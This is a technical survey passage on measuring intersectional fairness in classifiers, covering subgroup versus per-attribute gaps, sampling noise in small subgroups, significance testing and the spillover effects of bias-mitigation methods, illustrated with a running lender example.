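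The bound also fails for the size-weighted score from Kearns and colleagues if the score covers only the smallest subgroups and not whole groups such as women. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 40 people in four subgroups of 10. The model gives the favourable prediction to 9 out of 10 people in both subgroups on one side of an attribute, and to 1 out of 10 in both subgroups on the other side. Each subgroup's rate is 40 points from the overall rate of 50%. The score multiplies this gap by the subgroup's share of the people, which is a quarter, so it is only 10 points. The two whole groups defined by that attribute are also 40 points from the overall rate.

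Part of this difference comes from scale, because the 40 points are not weighted by size. But even after weighting, the attribute's groups score 20 points, twice the subgroup score. Kim and colleagues present the example as evidence that subgroup fairness does not imply fairness for each attribute. It is instead evidence of how weighting affects the score, since the unweighted intersectional gap is 80 points and the subgroups are clearly not treated fairly.

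**Missing subgroups.** Many evaluations skip subgroups that are too small to measure, so the bound no longer covers everyone. Suppose a model approves 50% of men of each race, 50% of 60 women of race A, and 10% of 20 women of race B. If the evaluation drops subgroups with fewer than 30 people, the intersectional gap is zero. But the sex gap is 10 points, because the model approves 32 of all 80 women, or 40%.

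This matters for training as well as evaluation. Kim and colleagues' mitigation method enforces fairness on both whole groups and sufficiently large subgroups. When they removed the whole-group constraints from training, per-attribute fairness could get worse even though the subgroup score was satisfactory.

### Gaps accumulate across attributes

The baseline's intersectional gap of 30 points is the sum of its sex gap and its race gap. The gaps add up because men of race A are in the better-off group for both attributes, while women of race B are in the worse-off group for both. The mean and the worst-attribute score can't show this sum because neither can exceed the largest single-attribute gap.

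Yang and colleagues give an example with three attributes. Half of all people have the favourable label, and three attributes, independent of one another, each divide the population in half. For each attribute, 60% of the people in one group and 40% of those in the other have the favourable label, so each gap is 20 points. The attributes are also independent among the people with the favourable label. It follows that each advantaged group a person belongs to multiplies their chance by 1.2, and each disadvantaged group multiplies it by 0.8:

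- People in all three advantaged groups have a chance of $0.5 \times 1.2^3 = 86.4\%$.
- People in all three disadvantaged groups have a chance of $0.5 \times 0.8^3 = 25.6\%$.

A classifier that reproduced these rates would have mean and worst-attribute scores of 20 points and an intersectional gap of about 61 points. With only two of the attributes, the intersectional gap would be 40 points, and the other two scores would still be 20. Intersectional gaps are therefore hard to compare between datasets with different numbers of attributes.

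The example also shows how a model like Z can arise unintentionally. Suppose someone wants to close all three gaps while changing as few labels as possible. Changing a label for a person in all three advantaged groups narrows all three gaps at once, so changing labels only in the two extreme subgroups requires the fewest changes. In Yang and colleagues' solution, the most advantaged subgroup goes from 86.4% to 46.4% and the least advantaged from 25.6% to 65.6%, while the other six subgroups keep their rates. This closes all three per-attribute gaps by changing 10% of the labels.

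However, the highest and lowest subgroups have swapped places and are still 27 points apart. Giving all eight subgroups the same rate would mean changing at least 14.8% of the labels. A method that maximizes accuracy subject to per-attribute constraints tends to leave subgroup gaps, because closing them lowers accuracy and the constraints don't require it.

### When per-attribute gaps determine the intersectional one

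Molina and Loiseau (2022), in *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, ask when one can calculate the intersectional score from the per-attribute ones. This would be valuable because the per-attribute scores need much less data. They use log-ratios between rates, as in differential fairness, and show that these add up across attributes under two conditions:

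1. The attributes are independent in the population, so that knowing a person's sex gives no information about their race.
2. The attributes are also independent among the people who receive each prediction.

The subgroup score is then the sum of the per-attribute log-ratios for whichever outcome gives the largest sum.

Model Z shows why the second condition is necessary. Sex and race are independent among its 800 applicants, since each subgroup has 200 people. But the 360 approved applicants include 110 men of race A, 110 women of race B, and only 70 people from each of the other two subgroups. Both per-attribute log-ratios are zero, while the subgroup score is 0.45.

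For the baseline, the sum of the log-ratios is close to the subgroup score. The log-ratios for approval are $\ln(50/40) = 0.22$ for sex and $\ln(55/35) = 0.45$ for race. They add up to 0.68 when summed before rounding, and the actual subgroup score is 0.69.

Molina and Loiseau concede that real data almost never meet their conditions. For a yes-or-no prediction, both conditions can hold only if at most one attribute has a gap. If men and people of race A were approved at higher rates, both would make up a larger share of approved applicants than of refused applicants. Combining the approved and refused applicants would then produce an association between sex and race in the whole population, which the first condition rules out.

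The rule can still hold for one outcome but not the other. In the three-attribute example, each log-ratio for the favourable label is 0.41, and they sum to the correct total of 1.22. For the unfavourable label, the rates of the extreme subgroups are 13.6% and 74.4%, a log-ratio of 1.70. This is well above the sum of the per-attribute log-ratios, so the rule is best treated as an approximation.

Molina and Loiseau also prove a bound that doesn't require independence. Pick a prediction at random, then pick two people at random among those who received it, and compare how likely their subgroups were to receive it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the log-ratio is no larger than

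$$\frac{2\sqrt{2}\, s^*}{\sqrt{\delta}} + \max_y \sum_k u_k(y),$$

where $u_k(y)$ is the largest log-ratio between groups of attribute $k$ for prediction $y$, and $s^*$ measures how far the attributes are from meeting the two independence conditions. The bound covers most comparisons and not all of them, so it permits severe treatment of a small subgroup.

The bound is also loose. Molina and Loiseau set $\delta = 0.1$, which makes the first term 8.9 times $s^*$. Even $s^* = 0.5$ would add 4.5 to the log-ratio, which would allow one subgroup's chance to be 87 times another's before counting any per-attribute gaps.

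Both results were tested on 1990 US census data covering about 2.5 million people, using a random forest that predicted poverty and 12 sets of eight protected attributes. The simple sum was reasonably close to the true subgroup score on average, while the bound was far above it. Combining strongly associated attributes into one, such as treating sex and race as a single attribute with four values, improved the approximation wherever the data had enough people in each combination.

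### Additive bias and true interactions

An intersectional gap can be large because several separate biases add up, as in the baseline, or because the model treats a particular combination in a way that neither attribute explains, as in model Z. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, separate the two using the interaction contrast. For two attributes with two values each, coded 0 and 1, it is

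$$\Delta = r_{11} - r_{10} - r_{01} + r_{00}.$$

The contrast is the sex gap in one race minus the sex gap in the other. The baseline favours men by 10 points in both races, so its contrast is (60 − 50) − (40 − 30) = 0. Model Z favours men by 20 points in race A and women by 20 points in race B, so its contrast is (55 − 35) − (35 − 55) = 40 points.

| | Sex gap | Race gap | Sum of the two | Intersectional gap | Interaction contrast |
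|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Model X | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Model Y | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Model Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

When the subgroups are the same size and the interaction contrast is zero, the intersectional gap equals the sum of the per-attribute gaps. Models X and Z have the same intersectional gap, but X is biased only on sex, while Z's bias comes only from an interaction between attributes.

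Kanubala and Valera use four labels for these patterns:

- Single-axis discrimination involves one attribute only (model X).
- Multiple discrimination involves separate effects that add up (the baseline and model Y).
- Intersectional discrimination involves only an interaction (model Z).
- Compounded discrimination involves separate effects and an interaction.

The distinction has legal consequences because a person who faces multiple discrimination can complain about each attribute separately. Kanubala and Valera argue that EU and US legal frameworks often don't accommodate a claim that cannot be split this way. The distinction also affects the choice of mitigation method. Closing the sex and race gaps by shifting everyone in a group equally would remove the baseline's intersectional gap, but it would not help model Z, which has no per-attribute gap.

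To find out whether existing metrics detect interactions, Kanubala and Valera simulated loan decisions for 10,000 people per dataset, with gender and race as binary attributes. They made one dataset without bias and one for each of the four types of discrimination. Four common intersectional metrics, including the size-weighted score and ratio-based scores, gave higher values for multiple than for intersectional discrimination, and the highest values for compounded discrimination. All four metrics rose when they strengthened either the additive effects or the interaction, so you can't tell from a high score which kind of bias is present.

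The finding that the metrics respond more strongly to additive bias is less secure, for two reasons. First, the simulation has no common scale for the strength of the two kinds of bias. The interaction had a coefficient of 2.0 and the additive effects had coefficients of 0.85 and 0.90, so the ranking may depend on those choices. Second, the interaction term affects only people with a value of 1 on both attributes, about a quarter of the sample, but this also shifts the average for their whole gender and their whole race. The "intersectional" dataset therefore has per-attribute gaps, which the definition rules out.

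The check on the unbiased dataset is weak too. Kanubala and Valera rescaled each metric so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1, so the least biased dataset scores 0 even if its raw value was not close to 0.

A common test for intersectional bias is whether a subgroup fares worse than each group it belongs to. Additive effects alone can produce this result. In the baseline, women are 5 points below the overall approval rate, race B is 10 points below, and women of race B are 15 points below, even though the interaction contrast is zero.

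*LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the standard test misleads, using 150 datasets created from language models' answers to questionnaires about fictional people. The datasets kept the effect of each attribute but removed every interaction. Combined with the usual check for statistical significance, the test wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of 738 subgroups per dataset, and at least one in every dataset. The significance check is partly responsible because it shuffles everyone's identity at random, which tests whether identity matters at all, not whether two attributes interact.

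An alternative test fits a regression with a separate effect for each value of each attribute and no interactions, then measures how far each subgroup's average is from the regression's prediction. It flagged an average of 0.09 subgroups per dataset. When interactions of known size were added, it found 84% of them, against 32% for the standard test with a corrected significance check. Across 13 real language models, the standard test flagged 7.1% of subgroups and the regression-based test flagged 3.0%, with only about nine subgroups per model flagged by both. The standard test therefore misses real interactions and reports false ones.

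Whether an interaction exists can also depend on whether rates are compared using differences or ratios. The baseline has no interaction in percentage points, but men's approval rate is 1.2 times women's in race A and 1.33 times women's in race B. In the example from Yang and colleagues, the ratios are constant, but with two of the attributes the rates are 72%, 48%, 48% and 32%, which gives a contrast of 8 percentage points. Rahul and colleagues found a related effect when they rounded answers to a questionnaire's four- or five-point scale. Rounding created small interactions, and their method then flagged interactions in 20% of datasets where they had planted none. A paper that reports an interaction should therefore state whether it used differences or ratios.

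### One model under three groupings

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, show how much these choices matter for a single trained model. They trained a neural network without any mitigation on ACSPublicCoverage, a dataset of about 1.1 million people from a US census survey, with sex, age and race as protected attributes. They then scored it in three formats:

- The binary format splits people into an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.
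- The parallel format measures each attribute separately and takes the worst result.
- The intersectional format measures every combination of the attributes.

The score is the largest relative distance between a group's average and the overall average, so 0.10 means that some group is 10% above or below the overall average. The table uses the model's scores between 0 and 1, not its yes-or-no decisions.

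| | Binary | Parallel | Intersectional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | 0.046 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Equal opportunity | 0.021 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

For statistical parity, the intersectional score is about ten times the binary score and almost three times the parallel score. Under a regulatory limit of 0.20, the model would pass on statistical parity in the binary and parallel formats but fail in the intersectional format. On equal opportunity, it would pass only in the binary format.

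The bound predicts the increase from the parallel to the intersectional score, because the parallel score is a worst-attribute score and this measure also compares weighted averages with the overall rate. The size of the increase was measured on only one model and one dataset, and some of it may be noise in the smallest subgroups.

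## Small subgroups and sampling noise

A selection rate measured on test data is an estimate. If a model approves 40% of a subgroup in general and the test set contains 100 of its members, the observed rate will often be 35% or 45%, depending on who is in the sample. A score that subtracts the lowest rate from the highest turns these random errors into apparent unfairness. Splitting the data into smaller subgroups makes this worse, so sample size alone can explain part of the difference between per-attribute and intersectional scores.

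### Why the highest-minus-lowest gap is biased upwards

Suppose a model approves exactly 40% of every group, so the true gap between groups is zero, and the test set has 1,600 people. The standard error of a rate $r$ measured on $n$ people, which is the typical size of its random error, is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. The last column shows the average gap an evaluation would find.

| Groups | People in each | Standard error of each rate | Expected gap |
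|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 1.7 points | 2 points |
| 4 | 400 | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| 8 | 200 | 3.5 points | 10 points |
| 16 | 100 | 4.9 points | 17 points |

The expected gap between the highest and lowest rates is larger with sixteen groups than with two, for two reasons. Each group has an eighth as many people, so the random error in its rate is 2.8 times as large. The highest and lowest of sixteen noisy rates are also, on average, about 3.1 times as many standard errors apart as two noisy rates are.

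The bias is upwards even when the model is unfair. The highest observed rate is at least as high as the observed rate of the subgroup that truly has the highest rate, and that observed rate is correct on average. The highest observed rate is therefore too high on average, or at best correct, and the lowest is too low. With $\hat r_s$ for the observed rate of subgroup $s$ and $r_s$ for the true one,

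$$E\left[\max_s \hat r_s - \min_s \hat r_s\right] \;\ge\; \max_s r_s - \min_s r_s .$$

The bias is small when the true rates are far apart, because noise rarely changes which subgroups come out highest and lowest. It is largest when the true rates are equal, so fairer models have more inflated measured gaps. Suppose the lender's baseline has a true gap of 30 points across four subgroups of 200 people, and a mitigation method removes the gap completely. The measured gap would fall from about 30 points to about 7, and the method would seem to have left some unfairness.

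Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. All six summary scores they tested, including the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest and the largest distance from the average, overstated the true disparity. They point out that this distorts comparisons between attributes. If age has 15 values and language has 40, a model can look more unequal on language even if the true variation is the same. A worst-attribute score has the same problem, because noise alone can make the attribute with the most groups come out worst.

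### The lender's models with error margins

Suppose the rates of the lender's four models are estimates from 800 test applicants, with 200 in each subgroup. The 95% margin on the difference between two subgroup rates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1} + \frac{r_2(1-r_2)}{n_2}},$$

which is about 10 points here. Model Y's intersectional gap of 12 points could therefore be anywhere from 2 to 22 points, and model Z's gap of 20 points anywhere from 10 to 30.

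Even this overstates the precision of the measurement, because the formula assumes two subgroups chosen in advance, but these were picked for having the highest and lowest approval rates. In this test, a perfectly fair model with the same overall approval rate would show an average gap of 7 points. It would show a gap of 12 points or more in 7% to 8% of samples, and almost never one of 20. The data are therefore good evidence that Z treats the subgroups differently and weak evidence that Y does, but they don't establish that Y's gap is smaller than Z's. If the lender had tested each model on a separate sample of 800 people, the margin of error on the 8-point difference between the two gaps would be about 14 points.

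Testing both models on the same people usually narrows the margin of error on the difference between the models, because they share some of the sampling error. These margins account only for which applicants are in the test set, not for the variation from retraining the same model.

Sampling noise raises some global scores more than others. For a perfectly fair model tested on these 800 applicants, the expected scores are 2.8 points for the mean of the sex and race gaps, 4.0 for the worst attribute and 7.2 for the intersectional gap. An intersectional score a few points higher than a per-attribute score therefore does not show that the model is less fair at the intersections.

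Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. To reduce the margin on a difference between two subgroups to 3 percentage points, the lender would need about 2,100 test applicants in each.

### Correcting the score

**Bias-corrected estimates.** Lum and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the bias of the highest-minus-lowest gap, but there is one for the variance of the rates across groups. On average, the observed variance equals the true variance plus the average squared standard error of the $K$ groups. They therefore subtract an estimate of the noise:

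$$\text{corrected variance} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(\hat r_k - \bar r)^2 \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\hat r_k(1-\hat r_k)}{n_k},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of the observed rates. If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

For model Y, the observed variance is 24 squared percentage points and the noise term is 12, so about half of the apparent variation is noise. For model Z, they are 133 and 12, so nearly all of the variation remains after subtracting the noise. The correction is easy to compute, but it changes the score to a variance, which doesn't identify the worst-off subgroup and which readers can't compare with published gaps.

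The bootstrap is a common way to compute an interval for any score. The evaluator draws hundreds of random samples from the test data with replacement, computes the score on each, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. This can fail badly for disparity scores, because each new sample adds its own random error to the error already in the test data.

Lum and colleagues checked how often such intervals contain the true variance, using 5,000 people in 100 equal groups and 1,000 repetitions. A good 95% interval should contain it about 95% of the time.

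| | No correction | Corrected once | Corrected twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups truly equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Groups truly unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |

Resampling adds noise that nearly doubles the sampling variance of each rate, and the second correction removes this noise. Without it, every interval for a perfectly fair model wrongly excluded zero. The highest-minus-lowest gap has a similar weakness because it is never negative and random error pushes it up. With sixteen subgroups, a bootstrap interval for the gap would almost never include zero, however fair the model.

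The correction can change a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on the Adult census income dataset and compared its true positive rates by race and by age. The uncorrected intervals showed a clear disparity on both attributes, but the twice-corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny, such as the oldest age group, which had about 15 people (0.1% of the test set).

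**Shrinkage.** Another remedy pulls the rates of small subgroups towards the average. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, use the formula

$$\tilde r_s = \frac{n_s}{n_s+\lambda}\,\hat r_s + \frac{\lambda}{n_s+\lambda}\,\bar r,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. They apply it to the stability of a model's explanations, but it works the same way for selection rates. Suppose the average approval rate is 50%, a subgroup has an observed rate of 20%, and $\lambda$ is 20. With 200 people in the subgroup, the adjusted rate is 22.7%. With only 20 people, it is 35%.

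Shrinkage reduces noise in the smallest subgroups, but if the model really does approve only 20% of their members, shrinkage also halves their measured disadvantage. The choice of $\lambda$ can even determine the result. Differential fairness has a similar constant, which Foulds and colleagues add to the counts. In *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) warn that with many protected attributes this constant determines the score, so the score carries no information about the model.

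### Testing each subgroup

The simplest remedy is to skip subgroups below a minimum size, such as 30 people. This is easy to apply and explain, but it leaves out a subgroup of 29 while treating one of 31 as reliable.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, instead keep every subgroup and make the evidence required depend on its size. Their procedure, SAFT, compares a subgroup's selection rate with that of everyone else and asks whether the difference could be sampling noise:

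1. Count the people with favourable and unfavourable predictions, inside and outside the subgroup.
2. If all four counts are at least 30, compute an ordinary 95% confidence interval for the difference.
3. Otherwise, start from a prior that treats all combinations of the four proportions as equally likely, update it with the counts, and simulate many plausible differences. The middle 95% of these form the interval.
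4. Report a violation if the interval excludes zero.

The second method matters because the usual formulas fail in tiny subgroups. One subgroup in Ferrara and colleagues' Adult test data had two members, both with unfavourable predictions. The ordinary interval for the difference was −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for two people. The bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two unfavourable predictions always gives two unfavourable predictions. The simulated interval was −19.0 to +48.8 points, which better reflects how uncertain an estimate from two people is. But this interval depends on the prior, and with priors based on the training data, its upper end fell to between 0 and 4 points.

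Ferrara and colleagues compared SAFT with a common rule that flags any difference above 10 points, using 20 random training and test splits of each dataset. For one small subgroup in COMPAS, the criminal justice dataset, the 10-point rule found a violation in about half of the splits, while SAFT found none. In a large Adult subgroup, SAFT detected a difference too small for the 10-point rule to flag. This sensitivity helps find real differences, but with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. A report therefore needs to give the size of each gap as well as the test result.

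A 5% error rate applies to each test separately, so testing a perfectly fair model on sixteen subgroups has a more than 50% chance of producing at least one false alarm. SAFT's published algorithm does not correct for this. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With sixteen subgroups of 100 people and a 40% selection rate, it raises the difference needed to flag a subgroup from about 10 percentage points to about 15. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups, so it misses fewer real gaps but allows some false alarms.

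### The significant-excess score

A list of flagged subgroups doesn't rank models, because it treats a gap just above the threshold like an enormous one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) turns the intervals into a continuous score. Let $\hat\phi(S)$ be the difference between subgroup $S$ and everyone else on the chosen rate, with a confidence interval from $\ell(S)$ to $u(S)$. The significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the interval, or zero if the interval contains zero:

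$$\mathcal{E}(S) = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ \ell(S)) & \text{if } \hat\phi(S) \ge 0,\\ \max(0,\ -u(S)) & \text{if } \hat\phi(S) < 0. \end{cases}$$

The global score is the average of $\mathcal{E}(S)$ over all subgroups. A subgroup that is 20 points behind contributes 10 points if its interval runs from −30 to −10, but nothing if the interval runs from −45 to +5. The intervals come from SAFT and are not corrected for multiple comparisons.

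The table shows the score for selection rates in the lender's four subgroups, first with the original number of applicants and then with ten times as many at the same rates. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Intersectional gap | Score with 800 applicants | Score with 8,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30 | 6.2 | 10.9 |
| Model X | 20 | 5.5 | 10.9 |
| Model Y | 12 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
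| Model Z | 20 | 5.5 | 10.9 |

The score separates Y from the other models, but Y scores near zero only because the sample is too small to confirm its gaps. With more data Y scores 2.7, so scores from test sets of different sizes are not comparable. The score is also an average, so it doesn't show how the excess is distributed. With 8,000 applicants, the baseline and Z have the same score, although the baseline has two subgroups far from the rest and two close to them, while Z has four at a moderate distance.

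The paper also introduces SAFER, a training method that mainly penalizes the part of each gap that noise could not explain. It compares SAFER with six other mitigation methods using the true-positive-rate version of the score. For each method, it takes the setting with the lowest log loss among those that at least halve the untreated model's score. Log loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the outcomes. A penalty on each subgroup's squared gap, regardless of the subgroup's size, came second on every dataset.

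| | Score of untreated model (points) | Log loss, SAFER | Log loss, squared-gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.0 | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 12.9 | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 0.1 | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.6 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ACS (US health coverage) | 9.0 | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER had the lowest log loss on all five datasets, but by small margins except on Adult. The comparison also favours SAFER, which aims to reduce the quantity used to decide which settings qualify. On German Credit, the untreated model averaged 0.3 statistically significant violations across 31 subgroups, so there was almost nothing to fix.

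A simulation with known gaps gives better evidence because its results also include the raw gaps. In subgroups with about six people who deserved the favourable label, the squared-gap penalty cut the average gap by 9.0 points on the training data but only 3.7 points on new data, because it had partly fitted the noise in the training sample. SAFER cut the gap by 9.8 points on the training data and 7.1 points on new data, at a similar log loss.

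### How finely to divide people

All of these methods take the list of subgroups as given. Kong (2022) argues in *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* that any definition of fairness as parity between subgroups leads to a dilemma about where to end that list.

One option is to keep dividing people into smaller subgroups. Kong imagines a hiring model trained on a company's past employees, among whom Asian men with work visas and East Coast degrees did well, while Asian men with US citizenship and West Coast degrees did not. The model learns to prefer the first group. If race and gender deserve protection, it is not obvious why visa status and university location don't. Thirty attributes with two values each give over a billion subgroups, and continued division eventually leaves one person in each. A single person's selection rate is either 0% or 100%, so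 the gap between the highest and lowest rates would be 100 points unless the model selected everyone or no one. Kong adds that parity between individuals no longer addresses the bias against women of colour that motivated the use of subgroups.

The other option is to stop adding attributes at some point. Kearns and colleagues criticized single-attribute audits for checking only a few arbitrarily chosen groups, and people who face discrimination based on disability or class could make the same criticism of an audit that covers only race and gender.

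Test sets become too small for reliable subgroup estimates long before the number of subgroups reaches a billion. Himmelreich and colleagues count three attributes with two values each, one with three, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which give 2,592 subgroups without including age. Even if people were spread evenly across these subgroups, a minimum of 30 per subgroup would require a test set of about 78,000 people.

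There are several replies to Kong:

- **Check only subgroups large enough to measure.** This is the position of Kearns and colleagues. Kong objects that a subgroup may be rare in the data because of the discrimination it faces, and that which groups count as relevant is a political question. Some groups are missing from the data altogether. Airport body scanners in the US required the operator to select "male" or "female", so an audit using those categories could not measure the false alarms that nonbinary travellers experienced.
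- **Check only legally protected attributes.** Kong replies that the law changes. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity is relatively recent, and an audit limited to the law would have ignored both.
- **Check what the data allow and admit the rest.** Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small subgroups makes the technical approach inadequate on its own, but argue that it is still worth evaluating every subgroup that has enough data.

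The third reply is the most convincing, if the evaluator decides which attributes matter separately from which subgroups the test set can measure. The choice of attributes depends on law, history and evidence of discrimination, and an evaluator can give reasons for it, while the subgroups that can be measured depend on sample size. Kong's argument is strong against letting sample size determine which attributes matter, but it does not show that a list of attributes with stated reasons is arbitrary. In the hiring example, one would need some reason to think that the difference between the two groups of Asian men was more than coincidence, a question Kong also raises.

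### When caution hides real harm

Ignoring uncertain gaps avoids reporting noise as unfairness, but it can also hide real unfairness. In the simulation from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, some subgroups had a true positive rate 15 points below that of the reference group. The test detected this gap in only about 9% of cases when a subgroup had about five people who deserved the favourable label, 52% when it had about 30, and 95% when it had about 120. A significant-excess score would usually be zero for the smallest of these subgroups, even though the gap was 15 points in all of them.

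Some subgroups are too small for a test to detect that they are at a disadvantage. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a model refuses 90% of people overall, their test can detect a disadvantage only in subgroups with at least 35 members, and in a subgroup of 35 only if all of them are refused.

Himmelreich and colleagues describe this as a choice about the burden of proof. They ask whether a model reaches some minimum accuracy $c$ for every subgroup. An "optimist" presumes that it does until the data show otherwise, and uses the upper end of each subgroup's interval. A "pessimist" presumes that it does not, and uses the lower end. If the observed accuracy on a subgroup of 25 people is 72%, the optimist accepts any $c$ up to 87%, while the pessimist accepts only up to 57%. The pessimist's rule protects small subgroups, but a handful of people can determine the result. On the German credit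 data, a subgroup of two men lowered the pessimist's score for the whole model to 12%.

The burden of proof also affects the incentive to collect data, because under the optimist's rule a developer can benefit from having few test cases for a badly served group. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on growing shares of the worst-scoring subgroup in each of 18 datasets, and found that both scores tended to rise. This is only mildly reassuring, because they measured accuracy on data that included the training examples, which a model can partly memorize.

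The size-weighted score of Kearns and colleagues creates a clearer incentive against collecting data. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but 15% accurate for a subgroup that makes up 1% of the data. Its weighted score is 0.7 points. If the developer collects data on this subgroup until it makes up 20%, and the accuracies stay the same, the score rises to 14 points, although the model is no less fair. In experiments on Adult and a bank marketing dataset, Himmelreich and colleagues found that the score rose for every small subgroup as they added more of its members.

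It is safest to report a subgroup with too little data as unresolved rather than fair. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends publishing the significant-excess score together with the raw gaps, their intervals, the number of people in each subgroup and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If there is reason to suspect harm in a subgroup too small to test, the paper suggests examining how the decision procedure works, which features it uses and what is known about past practice.

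## When mitigating one attribute worsens another

In the lender example, model X closed the race gap but doubled the sex gap. Real mitigation methods can have the same side effect. A spillover is a change in fairness on an attribute the method did not target, and an evaluation that scores only the targeted attribute will miss it.

### A test of 11 methods

The main evidence on spillover in tabular models comes from *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, in which Chen and colleagues tested 11 methods available by 2023. They used five datasets with two protected attributes each: Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending), Default (credit card customers), and Mep15 and Mep16 (two years of a US survey of healthcare use). The attributes are sex and race, except in Default, where they are sex and age. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a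 random forest and a neural network.

They applied each method to one attribute at a time and measured SPD, AOD and EOD on the other. Ten targets, four model types and three metrics give 120 scenarios per method. They repeated every experiment 20 times with a new random 70/30 split into training and test data, and averaged the results.

The table gives the share of scenarios in which Chen and colleagues found that fairness on the untargeted attribute got worse.

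| Method | What it changes | Worse | Worse, with a large effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic training examples | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| Reject option classification | Decisions close to the threshold | 85.0% | 68.3% |
| Meta fair classifier | Training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| Prejudice remover | Training objective | 70.8% | 45.0% |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training process | 64.2% | 40.0% |
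| Disparate impact remover | Feature values | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| FairMask | Protected attributes in new inputs | 50.0% | 18.3% |
| Reweighting | Weights of training examples | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Decisions, at random | 37.5% | 4.2% |
| MAAT | Combines fair and accurate models | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| Equalized odds processing | Decisions, at random | 22.5% | 3.3% |
| Average | | 57.5% | 29.1% |

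The 57.5% average counts any worsening, however small, so it is less bad than it sounds. If a method had no effect on the other attribute, random differences between runs would still make the gap slightly larger in about half of the scenarios, so reweighting's 49.2% is about what chance would produce.

The last column is more informative. It counts scenarios in which the worsening was statistically significant and had a Cliff's delta of at least 0.428. Across all pairs of one mitigated and one original run, Cliff's delta is the share in which the mitigated model is less fair minus the share in which it is fairer. At 0.428, the mitigated model is less fair in about 71% of pairs. With 20 runs of each model, chance alone would produce a delta this large in about 1% of scenarios.

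Spillover was much more common with some methods than with others, which the 29.1% average doesn't show. Five methods caused a large worsening in at least 40% of scenarios, five did so in fewer than 5%, and FairMask fell in between.

Cliff's delta, however, measures how consistently the gap grows relative to the variation between runs, so a large value does not mean a large gap. On a dataset as big as Adult, where results vary little, an increase of about one percentage point could count as large. For spillover, the paper gives only proportions of scenarios, so readers cannot tell how many points the untargeted gaps grew by.

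### Why correcting one attribute disturbs another

Chen and colleagues offer explanations for the three worst methods but did not test those explanations with experiments. For the meta fair classifier, they suggest only that the fairness objective for one attribute may conflict with fairness on others. Their explanations for Fair-SMOTE and reject option classification are more specific, and a small example of each shows how the harm can arise.

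**Fair-SMOTE** adds synthetic records to the training data until all combinations of group and label are equally common. Suppose a lender has these 1,000 past applicants and uses Fair-SMOTE to reduce sex bias.

| | Men A | Men B | Women A | Women B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 150 | 150 | 90 | 10 |
| Defaulted | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The training data contain 300 men who repaid, 300 men who defaulted and 300 women who defaulted, but only 100 women who repaid. Fair-SMOTE would create 200 more women who repaid. It builds them from the existing 100, so about 180 would belong to race A and 20 to race B. Half of each sex would then have repaid. But the repayment rate for race A would rise from 44% to 58%, and the rate for race B only from 35% to 38%. The gap between the races would grow from about 10 points to 21, and a model trained on these data would tend to learn the wider gap.

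Reject option classification changes decisions close to the threshold, where the model is least certain, approving people from the unprivileged group and refusing people from the privileged group. Chen and colleagues point out that people who are privileged on only one attribute, such as white women and non-white men, tend to be the ones the model is uncertain about.

Suppose each subgroup has 200 applicants, and the lender applies the method to its baseline model, targeting sex. The uncertain cases are 40 women of race A and 40 men of race B, and the baseline approves half of each group. The method approves all 40 women and refuses all 40 men.

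| Selection rate | Men A | Women A | Men B | Women B | Sex gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 50% | 40% | 30% | 10 | 20 |
| After | 60% | 60% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30 |

The sex gap disappears and the race gap grows by half. The mean of the two gaps stays at 15 points and the intersectional gap stays at 30, so a paper that reported only one of those scores would show no change. The race gap grows because the uncertain cases are concentrated in two subgroups. If each subgroup had the same number of them, the extra approvals and refusals would cancel out within each race.

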